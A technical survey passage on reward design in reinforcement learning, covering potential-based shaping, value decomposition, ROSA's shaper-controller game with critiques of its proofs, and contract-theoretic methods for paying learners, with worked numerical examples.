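With g = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the effective factor is 0.81. In the corridor, heading right from L is now worth 0.738, and staying for a reward of 0.1 a step is worth 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. Without interruptions, staying was worth 1 and heading right 0.857, so the learner preferred to stay. The risk of interruption reverses this preference because the rewards for staying arrive over a long time, while the reward at R is usually only a few steps away.

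This equivalence requires q to be the same in every state and for every action. If some actions make interruption more likely, the learner has a reason to avoid them, and no single discount factor captures that.

Interruptions can also cause a mismatch in shaping. If the designer treats an interruption as a terminal state with zero potential, the designed reward on the interrupted step is −Φ(s). The expected designed reward is g(1 − q)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which matches the learner's effective discount, so the potential terms still cancel. If the designer instead gives gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) before the interruption takes effect, a reward of gqΦ(s′) is left over at every step.

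### Using the parts to diagnose a reward

Engineers often build a reward from many parts. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a program lands a spacecraft, the reward combines bonuses for landing and staying upright with penalties for crashing and using fuel. When training fails, it is hard to tell from the total value which part is responsible.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate Q-value estimate for each part. The estimate for part i moves towards

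rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action from the learner's one shared policy. Because every estimate refers to that policy, their weighted sum is the learner's full Q-value. If each part assumed its own favourite next action, the sum would be too high, like the 1.8566 in the corridor.

The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks and uses the lower of their two estimates to counter a tendency to overestimate. The first decomposed version took the lower estimate separately for each part, which made the sum too low and hurt performance. The corrected version takes all the parts from whichever network has the lower total. With this correction and a method for reconciling conflicting gradients, the decomposed learner slightly outperformed the ordinary one across eight control tasks.

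A part of the learner's value can be large yet have almost no effect on behaviour, if it is about the same whatever the learner does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore defined a part's influence as the distance between the best action with that part and the best action without it. In the extreme case, potential-based shaping has a Q-value of −Φ(s) for every action, so its influence on an optimal policy is zero however large the potential. Recomputing the optimal policy without each part would take too long, so they compared single steps of policy improvement.

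The engineers used the separate estimates to find information missing from the learner's observations and errors in its predictions. They also found penalties that discouraged exploration early on, which they could then phase in gradually. A designer can also change the weights on the parts and recompute the current policy's value without new training, but the learner still has to find the best policy for the new weights.

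*Value decomposition networks*, despite the similar name, split a team's joint value into one part for each agent.

### Setting a price on help

Three years later, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, used a two-part split to choose a designed reward. In their experiments, a small language model does household tasks, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. At each step, a second model, the helper, decides whether to call in a better-trained model for that step. Success earns the helper 1, and each request costs it a price. For any policy of the helper,

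V = S − price × M,

where S is the expected discounted success and M is the expected discounted number of requests. S is the task part, and the charge for requests is the designed part.

The designer must find a penalty per request that keeps the helper within a budget of requests. For each policy, V is a straight line in the penalty, and it falls faster the more the policy asks for help. The optimal value at any penalty is the highest of these lines. As the penalty rises, policies with fewer requests become optimal, so an optimal helper never asks more at a higher penalty. The designer can therefore find a suitable penalty by repeatedly halving the search range. The resulting number of requests may not match the budget exactly, because M jumps when one policy replaces another.

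Testing a penalty for requesting help takes little computation. Min and colleagues first recorded how tasks unfolded with help at random moments, and trained a model to predict success from each state. For each penalty, they then solved the recorded MDP by dynamic programming, which also gave the expected number of requests. They trained the helper to copy the resulting decisions only after this search. Their rule for deciding whether to request help multiplies each choice's expected number of requests by a probability of success. This multiplication does not follow from the formula for V, so the computed policy may not be exactly optimal.

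The results on the harder of their two kinds of task were:

| When the small model gets help | Tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random, 10% setting | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At random, 30% setting | 50.0% | 2.9 |
| When predicted success is low, 10% setting | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained helper, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained helper, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
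| Trained helper, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Always | 67.5% | 7.8 |

At the middle penalty, about one request per task raised success by 32.5 percentage points. Always asking took 6.8 more requests per task and added only 5 points. Ignoring discounting, constant help is better only if avoiding a request is worth less than 0.0074 of a success. With only 40 test tasks, the 5 points amount to two tasks, and the difference in success between the middle and low penalties is one task.

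Asking the better model for help whenever success looked unlikely did worse than asking at random. The better model would improve the situation for a step, then the small model would take over and end up in a difficult state again, which triggered another request. The rule depends only on the current state's difficulty, whereas M also counts the requests likely to follow.

The predicted number of requests matched the actual number, 0.4, at the high price, but was only half the actual number at the low price (1.1 against 2.2). A designer with a large budget who trusted the prediction could therefore overspend badly.

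The gains also depended on the kind of help. When a request triggered a short search over possible actions instead of a call to the better model, the trained helper completed 50% of tasks with 3.2 requests. This was only slightly better than requesting help at random, which led to 48% completion with 3.7 requests.

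## A game between a reward shaper and a controller

Potential-based shaping requires someone to choose the potentials. In ROSA, an algorithm that Mguni and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2023, the designer is a second learning program, called the Shaper. It chooses the potentials while the learner, called the Controller, is still training.

### One step of the game

At step t, once the learner has acted, the designer decides whether to switch shaping on. If shaping is on, the designer picks a number bₜ, and the learner receives

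fₜ = bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ

on top of its task reward. The designer cannot affect the next state directly, and it does not choose when shaping stops. Once on, it ends after each step with a fixed probability.

Control theorists call a policy that decides when to turn something on or off a switching control. Because each activation has a fixed cost, the designer needs to learn good numbers only for the few states where it uses shaping. With Iₜ equal to 1 when shaping is on and 0 when it is off, the two players maximise

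- learner: the expected sum of γᵗ × [r(sₜ, aₜ) + fₜIₜ]
- designer: the expected sum of γᵗ × [r(sₜ, aₜ) + fₜIₜ + L(sₜ) − cₜ]

The cost cₜ is 1 on a step where shaping switches on and 0 otherwise. L is the designer's novelty bonus, which shrinks as the learner revisits a state.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and shaping switches on at step 5 and off at step 8. ROSA's theory requires the designer's number to be zero at both steps. The designer picks 2 at step 6 and 3 at step 7.

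| Step | Designer's number | Added reward | Value discounted to step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (on) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 − 2/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 8 (off) | 0 | −3/0.9 = −3.33 | −2.43 |

The last column sums to zero whatever numbers the designer picks, as long as the learner receives the final penalty of 3.33. If the task ends at step 7 or shaping stops before the penalty at step 8, the learner keeps 2.43.

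To solve the game, Mguni and colleagues use a version of value iteration in which the state includes the position of the switch, I:

V(s, I) = max{ r + f − 1 + γE[V(s′, I′)], max over a of (r(s, a) + γE[V(s′, I)]) }.

The first entry is the value of switching now, which carries a penalty of 1 and moves the switch to a new position I′. The second is the value of not switching. The updates converge, as they do in zero-sum games. The equation uses a single V for both players, which makes sense only if their interests coincide.

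### What an optimal designer gains

Mguni and colleagues prove that the learner's optimal policies are the same with and without the designer. They also prove that the game has a stable point, a Markov perfect equilibrium, and that learning converges to it. Finally, they prove that from some round of training onwards, the learner earns at least as much from the task as it would have earned alone.

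The first claim follows from the cancellation, and it leaves the designer little to gain. Once the shaping terms sum to zero and the novelty bonus has faded, the designer's objective is

expected task return − expected discounted cost of switching.

Suppose the learner starts in L and already follows the optimal policy in the corridor. A designer that never switches gets 0.8566. If it switches once, on the first step, it gets 0.8566 − 1 = −0.1434, and the learner behaves the same way. An optimal designer therefore never switches. This holds against any fixed policy that depends only on the state, however bad the policy is and even while the novelty bonus lasts, because the designer cannot affect which states such a learner visits. Commitment would not help either, because the learner's best responses to any announced shaping are the task's optimal policies, which all earn the same task return.

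At the stable point, the learner acts optimally and the designer never switches. A learner that converges to an optimal policy on its own would reach the same result, so the designer can help only by making learning faster or more reliable.

The proof does not account for this because it treats the total cost of switching as a constant. The designer and the learner then appear to maximise the same quantity, which leads to the conclusion that any pair of policies with the highest task return is an equilibrium. An optimal learner paired with a designer that switches ten times is a counterexample, since the designer would do better to switch nine times. The game still has an equilibrium, formed by an optimal learner and a designer that never switches.

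The fourth claim, eventual improvement, has a similar weakness. The learner's value converges to the same optimum with or without the designer, so the improvement in the limit is zero. Convergence also doesn't show which learner has the higher value after finitely many rounds. Suppose that after m rounds the value is 1 − 1/m with the designer and 1 − 1/m² without it. Both approach 1, but the learner with the designer has the lower value in every round after the first. If both learners reach an exactly optimal policy in finite time, the claim holds, but only because their values are equal from then on.

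The convergence theorem covers Q-learning with values stored in a table or computed as a weighted sum of fixed features. With a weighted sum, the error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, which is about 7 times at γ = 0.99. The experiments use PPO with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

In a 2026 review of adaptive shaping methods, Bahrpeyma credits ROSA with converging under its own assumptions, but not with exactly preserving the optimal policy. Of the 21 methods he compares that add to the task reward, none both selects its shaping by measured return and exactly preserves the optimal policy. He does not regard the two as incompatible, but choosing rewards by their measured effect does not ensure that they take a form that cancels out.

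### How cancelling rewards might still help

The rewards in the table balance only for a learner that takes all of them into account. Early in training, a learner may react to the reward of 2 at step 6 before it has learned to predict the penalty of 3.33 at step 8. The reward could draw it into a part of the environment it would otherwise have been slow to explore.

To exploit this deliberately, the designer would need to account for how its rewards change the learner's next policy. ROSA's update cannot measure this effect directly. The program records 128 steps of play at a time, with both policies fixed, and then updates both. Within a recording, switching shaping on cannot change the states that follow, so an accurate estimate of the designer's gradient would include the penalty for switching but not any later improvement in the learner.

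The published pseudocode also departs from the theory in ways that could stop the rewards from cancelling. It adds 0.95bₜ₊₁ − bₜ to the reward, but the returns use a discount factor of 0.99. This leaves −0.04 times the designer's number for each state the learner enters with shaping on. The pseudocode also draws bₜ₊₁ again at the next step, so the number it subtracts may differ from the one it added, and it doesn't set the numbers to zero when the switch changes.

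Finally, the implementation standardises all rewards and clips them to between −1 and 1. Clipping alone would turn the added rewards in the table into 1, 0.78 and −1, leaving the learner with a net gain of 0.80. The learners in the experiments may therefore have been optimising something other than the task. Such a gain could also give the designer a reason to switch that is not in the theory.

### Two earlier methods that learn from the learner's response

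*LIRPG*, the algorithm in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), connects the designed reward to the learner's next policy. The learner takes a gradient step on the sum of task reward and designed reward. The designer then calculates how a small change in the designed reward would have altered that step, and adjusts the designed reward so that the updated policy collects more task reward.

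For example, suppose a learner picks one of two actions, with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) for the first, and θ starts at 0. The first action earns a task reward of 1 and a designed reward of η, and the second earns nothing. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's update moves θ to 0.025 × (1 + η). The probability of the better action, which is also the expected task reward, then rises by about 0.006 for each unit of η. A designer following this slope would raise η. ROSA's designer update omits the corresponding slope because it holds the learner's policy fixed.

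LIRPG improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested, and in four of five simulated robot tasks with rewards delayed by 20 steps. The learners with and without LIRPG used the same architecture and settings. But the method accounts only for the reward's immediate effect on learning, and a reward that helps the next update may hinder later ones. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extended the idea to rewards chosen for their effect over the learner's whole lifetime, as in the original optimal reward problem.

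*BiPaRS*, from *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), begins with a shaping reward f that an engineer has already written. The learner trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

and the designer adjusts the weights z to increase the task return of the resulting policy. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes this as a nested optimisation, with the weights on the upper level and the policy on the lower. A weight of zero ignores a bad suggestion, and a negative weight can turn it into a good one. In the corridor, for instance, a weight of −1 would turn the payment of 0.1 for staying in L into a charge. In tests on Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and on simulated robots, BiPaRS used helpful shaping rewards and ignored or reversed harmful ones.

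Neither LIRPG nor BiPaRS has a theorem that changing the reward leaves the optimal policy the same. Mguni and colleagues presented ROSA as an advance on both kinds of method because it has such a theorem, needs no shaping reward as a starting point, and updates the designer and the learner at the same time instead of in turn.

### What the experiments found

Mguni and colleagues first tested ROSA in three mazes. One had an easy-to-reach goal worth 0.5 and a harder-to-reach goal worth 1. The learner with ROSA went to the easier goal at first and later switched to the better one, as the designer placed rewards along the path there. At a discount factor of 0.99, the better goal is worth more unless it is at least 69 steps farther away, so a learner without ROSA has the same reason to go there if it explores enough.

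The second maze had two rooms joined by a gateway, and the only positive reward was in the far room. ROSA solved it by concentrating shaping rewards around the gateway, and the other methods did not solve it. In the third maze, which had a large area with no reward, ROSA did better than RND, a method that gives the learner a novelty bonus directly. RND kept rewarding visits to the empty area, while ROSA's designer learned to ignore it.

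On larger tasks, ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on the Atari game Gravitar and on a version of Cartpole that gave a penalty only when the pole fell. It performed about as well as the best competitor on Super Mario and on another Atari game, Solaris. On Solaris, RND and another curiosity method started well and then deteriorated, while ROSA did not deteriorate.

In further tests on a 25 × 25 grid, ROSA worked best when the novelty bonus came from RND and less well when it came from a simple count of visits. Even without a bonus, ROSA beat plain PPO. A designer with no bonus can gain only from a higher task return, which switching cannot raise while the learner's policy is fixed. The improvement must therefore have come from the effect of shaping on learning, or from shaping rewards that did not cancel out.

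In the first maze, a designer that had to shape every state needed almost 50,000 more steps to bring the learner to an average return of 0.5. A different maze had two equally distant goals, one worse than the other. When the experimenters made a learner's actions more random there, the designer gave stronger rewards to steer it away from the worse goal.

ROSA worked well only if the switching cost was between roughly 0.01 and 0.1, and Mguni and colleagues say that users must tune the cost for each environment. An exactly optimal designer would never switch at any positive cost. The size of the cost matters in practice because the trained designer is not exactly optimal.

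### An outside test

Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, compared ROSA with ten other methods on 14 tasks with very rare rewards. They trained each method ten times per task and averaged the final returns over 100 episodes. ROSA did better than plain PPO on five tasks, the same on three and worse on six. Against RND, it did better on two tasks, the same on three and worse on nine. Some of the widest differences were:

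| Task | PPO | RND | ROSA | ReLara | SASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 5,494 | 4,294 | 2,422 | 6,738 |
| Freeway | 0 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Solaris | 1.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 20.3 | 42.1 |
| Robot arm reaching a target | 79.5 | 69.3 | 0.1 | 187.9 | 170.2 |
| Mountain Car | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ROSA helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO never scored, but it scored almost nothing on the reaching task, where PPO did reasonably well. Tuning may partly explain this, since Ma and colleagues used the same settings on every task and ROSA's switching cost needs adjusting. Even so, ROSA can perform far worse than PPO, the algorithm it builds on, so it does not deliver the improvement that the theory predicts.

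ReLara, an earlier method by Ma and co-workers, also trains a second program to supply rewards. It beat ROSA on 13 of the 14 tasks, but Bahrpeyma finds no theorem showing that ReLara preserves the optimal policy or that its two programs converge.

SASR, Ma and colleagues' new method, had the best or equal best score on 12 tasks, and it has no second player. It rewards the learner for entering states that often appeared in past successes. To avoid overconfidence, it draws the reward from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers from 0 to 1. A state with 3 successes and 7 failures gets an average draw of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 300 successes and 700 failures, the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.014. A state the learner has never visited averages 0.5, so unexplored states look attractive where most attempts fail. These rewards do not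 cancel out, and they can change which policy is best.

### Several learners at once

With one learner, every optimal policy has the same value, so the designer cannot improve the final outcome. A team of learners, however, can settle on a bad equilibrium, and temporarily steering it towards a better one can have a lasting benefit. *LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROSA to such teams. Its designer, the Generator, observes the state and everyone's actions. It adds the same kind of cancelling reward as in ROSA, incurs a penalty for each switch, and receives a bonus when the team tries an unfamiliar combination of state and actions.

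In one test of LIGS, two learners could collect an apple only if both tried at once, and a learner that tried alone received a penalty. If neither tries, neither gains by starting alone, so doing nothing is a stable point. The theory behind LIGS wrongly treats every stable point as a solution to the team's problem. In practice, the designer learned to switch shaping on near the apple only when both learners were within two cells of it, which encouraged them to arrive together. LIGS learned this task faster than the other methods.

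In a second test, the learners could collect small rewards in one part of a grid, or larger ones in another part only if they went there together. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, took about 400,000 episodes to match the rewards that LIGS reached quickly. In a third test, a race to collect an apple before an opposing team, MAPPO did as well as LIGS and the remaining methods learned nothing. LIGS also had the highest win rates on five maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, but each method had only three training runs.

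### What came after

Recent methods mostly keep a second program that adjusts rewards but give up the guarantee. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a teacher program sets weights between 0 and 1 on several auxiliary rewards as a robot's abilities change, while the main reward for completing the task stays in place. Bahrpeyma reports that the method improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and with a real off-road vehicle.

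Changing the weights can break the cancellation even if the auxiliary reward is potential-based. If the weight changes from w to w′ between steps, the reward has to be γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s) for the terms to cancel. Multiplying the ordinary shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), by w leaves a remainder. Bahrpeyma therefore suggests letting the second program learn only the potentials, from any source of information, and computing the reward from them with a formula whose terms always cancel. He cites a 2026 method that learns potentials from a vision-language model's preferences, but he has not verified its guarantee.

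For teams, *ARMS* (2026) trains one shaping function shared by all the learners, which can either add to the task reward or replace it. It acknowledges that shaping can change the learners' final policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) examines a setup with no central designer, where each learner trains its own shaping function on its local observations.

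Another alternative is to change the reward less often. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes general-purpose AI models that write a reward function, wait for a training run to finish, and revise the function based on the results. One such system, RF-Agent, searches over all the rewards it has tried instead of always improving the current best one. A designer that works this way needs far more training runs, but unlike ROSA's designer, it can see how each reward affected learning.

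## Paying a learner through contracts

The designer in ROSA trains the learner whose rewards it sets, and those rewards are only numbers in a program. When the learner belongs to someone else, the designer has to give up something of its own to change the learner's rewards, and it often cannot see what the learner does. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies this situation, and since 2024 several groups have combined it with reinforcement learning.

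### Hidden action and limited liability

In the standard one-shot model, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) credits to Holmström and to Grossman and Hart, the learner picks an action a at a cost c(a). Chance then picks an outcome o with probability P(o | a). The designer sees the outcome but not the action, so it posts a contract in advance that lists a payment b(o) for each outcome. The players' expected payoffs are

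- learner: Σ P(o | a) × b(o) − c(a)
- designer: Σ P(o | a) × [u(o) − b(o)]

where the sums run over outcomes and u(o) is what outcome o is worth to the designer. A good outcome makes effort more likely but does not prove it, so the designer sometimes pays for luck. Limited liability means that b(o) is never negative.

In the one-step problem inside the three-state game, limited liability lowers the designer's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.5. The costly action costs the learner 0.8 and raises the chance of L from 0.1 to 0.9. The best contract pays 1 for L, leaving the learner with 0.1 and the designer with 0.5. If the designer could fine the learner 0.1 for R, it would need to pay only 0.9 for L. The learner would still get 1 more for L than for R, so the costly action would still be worth taking, but the learner would expect 0 and the designer 0.6. A designer that saw actions could also get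 0.6 by paying 0.8 for the costly action itself, so hidden action hurts the designer in this problem only because the designer cannot impose fines.

No contract can make the learner choose certain actions. Suppose the learner also has a middle action that costs 0.5 and produces L with probability 0.5. The learner will choose it over the free action only if the contract pays at least 1.25 more for L than for R. But whenever that difference exceeds 0.75, the learner prefers the costly action to the middle one, so it never chooses the middle one.

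### A contract in every state

Ivanov and colleagues place a problem of this kind in every state of an MDP. The outcome also influences the next state, where the designer offers a new contract. The learner's policy must include a response to each of the infinitely many contracts that the designer could offer in a state.

The learner's Q-value has a structure that makes this manageable. Suppose the designer will follow the policy ρ from the next step on. By taking action a in state s, the learner gets its task reward r(s, a), the payment for the outcome, and the discounted value of the next state. The current contract changes neither the later offers nor the transition probabilities, so it enters only through the payment:

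Q((s, b), a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × b(o) + K(s, a),

K(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state under ρ.

The first term is the expected immediate payment, and K contains the task reward and the continuation value. The learner only has to learn K, one number for each state and action. It can then find its response to any contract by adding each action's expected payment to K and comparing the totals.

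The same formula gives the designer the cheapest contract for any action a that it wants in state s. It solves

minimise Σ P(o | s, a) × b(o)

subject to, for every other action a′,

Σ P(o | s, a) × b(o) + K(s, a) ≥ Σ P(o | s, a′) × b(o) + K(s, a′),

with every b(o) at least 0. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. The designer solves one for each action, works out what each action would bring it now and later after the payment, and picks the best.

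With two actions and two outcomes, a single division gives the solution. In the one-step problem, K is 0.8 lower for the costly action, which makes L more likely by 0.8, so the payment for L must be 0.8/0.8 = 1. If reaching s_L is worth 0.1 more to the learner than reaching s_R, the gap in K shrinks by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to 0.72, and a payment of 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 is enough.

### Alternating between the two players

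The algorithm of Ivanov and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with any policy for the designer, such as never paying.
2. Solve the learner's MDP to find its best response to every contract in every state, on the assumption that the designer keeps to its current policy afterwards.
3. Solve the designer's MDP against those responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the designer's policy stops changing.

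In a variant of the three-state game, L is worth nothing to the designer in s_R. In the first round, the learner expects no later payments, so it wants 1 for L in any state. The designer offers 1 in s₀ and s_L and nothing in s_R. In the second round, the learner expects 0.1 from reaching s_L and nothing from reaching s_R, so 0.9 is enough in s₀. The designer lowers its offer there, and the designer's total rises from 0.95 to 1.04. A third round changes nothing. In the original game, the designer needed an empty threat to pay less in s₀, but here it has no reason to pay in s_R, so the learner can count on getting nothing there.

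Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the steps run from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. No step follows the last one, so the learner's responses there are correct whatever policy the designer started with, and the designer's offers there are correct after one round. In the second round, the learner values the last step correctly, which makes its responses correct one step earlier. Each further round settles at least one more step. This is backward induction, but the algorithm updates all states in every round and doesn't have to work through the steps in order, so both players can use Q-learning without a model of the environment.

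The proof requires exact solutions in both MDPs and a learner that breaks ties in the designer's favour. The learner must also have a response ready for offers the designer has not yet made, because otherwise the designer could not tell what a new offer would achieve.

In a second theorem, Ivanov and colleagues claim that each round applies a contraction to the designer's Q-function, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two Q-functions. They conclude that every round brings the policy closer to equilibrium, so stopping early still gives a partial solution. The theorem holds within a round, while the learner's policy is fixed, but fails for the whole round because a tiny change in the designer's Q-values can change its offers and hence the learner's responses.

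In the original three-state game, a single round can move two almost identical Q-functions for the designer far apart. Suppose the first gives an offer of 1 in s_R a slightly higher value than an offer of nothing, and the second gives it a slightly lower value. In the next round, the learner needs an offer of at least 1 in s₀ in the first case, but only 0.9 in the second. An offer of 0.95 in s₀ is then worth 0.56 to the designer in the first case and 1.05 in the second. The published proof uses a converse of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a contraction under some measure of distance, but not necessarily this one. The first theorem gives a better argument for stopping early, since after k rounds the last k steps are already exact.

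Without a last step, the algorithm can cycle. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states and γ = 0.9. The designer gains 1.5 whenever the game switches state. A switch happens with probability 0.9 if the learner makes an effort and 0.1 if it does not, and effort costs the learner 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If the learner expects no later payments, the designer offers 1.25 for leaving the first state. But if the learner expects this offer every time, it has a reason to stay, because it will sometimes switch by chance and collect the payment without effort. It then requires 1.65 to make the effort, which is more than the designer is willing to pay, so the designer goes back to offering nothing and the cycle starts again. When the designer can see actions, one round is enough even without a last step.

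### Errors and nudging

In practice, both players estimate their Q-values with neural networks. Ivanov and colleagues let the designer read the learner's estimates during training, because the linear program needs K. A designer seldom has such access to someone else's learner, so the researchers then fix the designer's policy and test it on a separate learner whose values the designer cannot read.

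Since the cheapest contract leaves the learner indifferent, any error in K may make it choose another action. Let δₜ and εₜ be the largest errors that learning adds to the designer's and the learner's Q-values at step t. They accumulate backwards from the last step:

Dₜ = δₜ + γDₜ₊₁ and Eₜ = εₜ + γEₜ₊₁.

The estimates for two actions can each be wrong by Eₜ, in opposite directions. To be sure of the action it wants, the designer therefore adds a margin of 2Eₜ to every constraint in the linear program. With this nudging, it can count on a value of at least

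optimal value − 2D₀ − 2 × Σ γᵗEₜ / d.

Here d measures how well outcomes distinguish actions. Each action the designer might want has an outcome that best separates it from the others, by being more likely under that action than under any other, and d is the smallest of these gaps in probability. In the one-step problem d is 0.8, so a margin of 0.01 raises the payment for L by 0.0125. Without nudging there is no useful guarantee, because the learner may switch to an action that is worthless to the designer and still collect some payments.

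The bound is pessimistic for long games. With ten steps, no discounting, d = 0.8 and an error of 0.01 at each step for both players, it allows a loss of 1.58. The bound also requires d to be positive. Ivanov and colleagues argue that it always is when there are at least as many outcomes as actions, but this fails if one action's outcome probabilities are the average of two others', because no outcome is then more likely under that action than under both of the others.

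Their first experiment did much better than the bound. They generated three random game trees, each with ten levels and 1,023 states. As in the three-state game, the learner chose in each state between a free action and a costly one, which had different chances of a good outcome. The costs and the designer's gains were random, and in equilibrium the designer paid for effort in about 60% of states. Both players trained at the same time instead of in turn. Without nudging, the designer's payoff came within 1 to 2% of the optimum against a learner that best-responded exactly. The designer aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states, so most of its mistakes were probably in states the game seldom reached or where the choice mattered little.

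### The Coin Game

With several learners, the designer also has to worry about which equilibrium they reach. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, here shown as one learner's payoffs:

| Learner's choice and payments | Other learner defects | Other learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate, no payments | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate, 1 paid to each if both cooperate | 0 | 4 |
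| Cooperate, 2 also paid to a lone cooperator | 2 | 4 |

Paying 1 to each learner when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, and independent learners may well settle on it. If the designer also promises 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other learner does. The designer pays nothing extra as long as both cooperate.

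The Coin Game poses a similar dilemma over 50 steps, in which a red and a blue learner collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid. A learner earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. The pair does best if each learner takes only its own colour, but selfish learners take both. The designer aims first to maximise the pair's total reward, or welfare, and second to keep payments low. At each step it recommends an action to each learner and pays those that comply.

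Finding payments that work against every possible policy of the other learner would take too much computation, so the designer trained as if each learner would either follow every recommendation in an episode or ignore them all. New learners then trained from scratch with the designer's policy fixed.

In training, the designer achieved the same welfare as fully cooperative learners while paying out just over 30% of it. The new learners came close to the same welfare at about the same cost, and they followed the recommendations in 80 to 90% of states. Ivanov and colleagues found that each learner's own policy earned it about as much on average as the recommended one. A simpler scheme that paid out a constant share of welfare, at the same overall cost, achieved much less welfare, paying too much in some states and too little in others.

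A smaller version, with a 3 × 3 grid and 20 steps, exposed a weakness in the training shortcut. The designer again seemed to succeed in training, but the new learners fell short of full cooperation and the designer did no better than the constant-share scheme. The learners had found policies that earned 5 to 10% more than the recommended one when the other learner also departed from its recommendations. Raising payments by 10% of welfare brought welfare to the cooperative level and increased the share of recommendations followed from around 80% to around 90%. The constant-share scheme still fell short with the same increase.

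### Learning contracts with bounded regret

In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study how much a designer loses while learning which contracts work. They measure this loss as regret, the total shortfall over N episodes compared with using the best contract from the start. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

In their model, payments depend on the next state. The designer announces its contracts for the whole episode, the learner best-responds, and the designer sees each action after paying for the outcome. For any fixed behaviour of the learner,

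designer's value = expected gains − learner's costs − learner's net value.

The behaviour determines the first two terms, so the designer does best by leaving the learner as little as it can. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Wu and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Payments depend on | Steps per episode | Does the designer know the learner's costs? | Regret grows at most like |
|---|---|---|---|
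| Actions | One | No | √N |
| Outcomes | One | No | N^(2/3) |
| Outcomes | One | Yes | √N |
| Outcomes | Many | Yes | √N |

For a million episodes, √N is 1,000 and N^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.001 and 0.01 per episode.

The slower rate comes from a simple method. The designer spends N^(2/3) episodes getting the learner to try every action, which gives estimates of the outcome probabilities with an error of about N^(−1/3). It then uses the contract that looks best and loses about N^(−1/3) in each remaining episode, or about N^(2/3) in total. Most of the exploration is of actions the designer does not want, but the designer needs to know their outcome probabilities to make them unattractive to the learner.

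Outcome probabilities are easier to learn when the designer knows the learner's costs. As the designer varies a contract, the learner at some point switches from one action to another, and the designer can find that point by binary search. Several such points determine the boundary between the two actions. The boundary alone gives the differences in costs and outcome probabilities only up to a common scale, because doubling both would leave it unchanged. If the designer knows the costs, the scale is fixed and the boundary also gives the differences in probabilities.

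The bounds for one-step contracts with outcome-based payments require every action to make some set of outcomes more likely than any other action does, by at least a fixed amount. The middle action in the earlier example does not meet this condition. The many-step result needs similar conditions. One of its two methods uses data efficiently but is slow to compute. The other is fast, but its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. If the relevant probability gap is 0.5, this factor is 512 for ten steps.

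Learning is even harder when learners differ in ways the designer cannot see. For one-shot contracts with hidden types, Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that regret can grow almost in proportion to N. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) studies whether regret can grow more slowly when there are only two actions, so that the designer only has to find the right threshold between types that make the effort and types that do not. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies hidden types in stochastic games with several learners, who can reject a contract and end the game.

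### Contracts that depend on the past

In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study how to compute the best contracts for a designer who knows the full game and can commit to them. In their main example, the learner first chooses between two routes to the same state. One costs the learner 1/4 and is worth 1 to the designer, and the other costs nothing and is worth nothing. In the final state, the designer gains 2 if the learner makes an effort that costs it 1/2. Because a lower-cost action sometimes gives the same outcome, the designer has to pay 3/4 for this effort, which leaves the learner 1/4 better off.

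A designer whose offers depend only on the state and the step must pay 1/4 for the first choice and 3/4 for the second, and nets 2. A designer that remembers the route can pay nothing for the first choice and offer 3/4 for the second only if the learner took the costly route. The learner takes that route because its later gain of 1/4 covers the cost. The designer then nets 9/4.

Remembering whole histories would be impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the game. Bollini and colleagues prove that the designer can replace the history with a single number, the future payoff it has promised the learner. Each offer depends on the state and the current promise, and each outcome leads to a new promise. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time by restricting promises to a grid of values. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that uses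 no memory is NP-hard.

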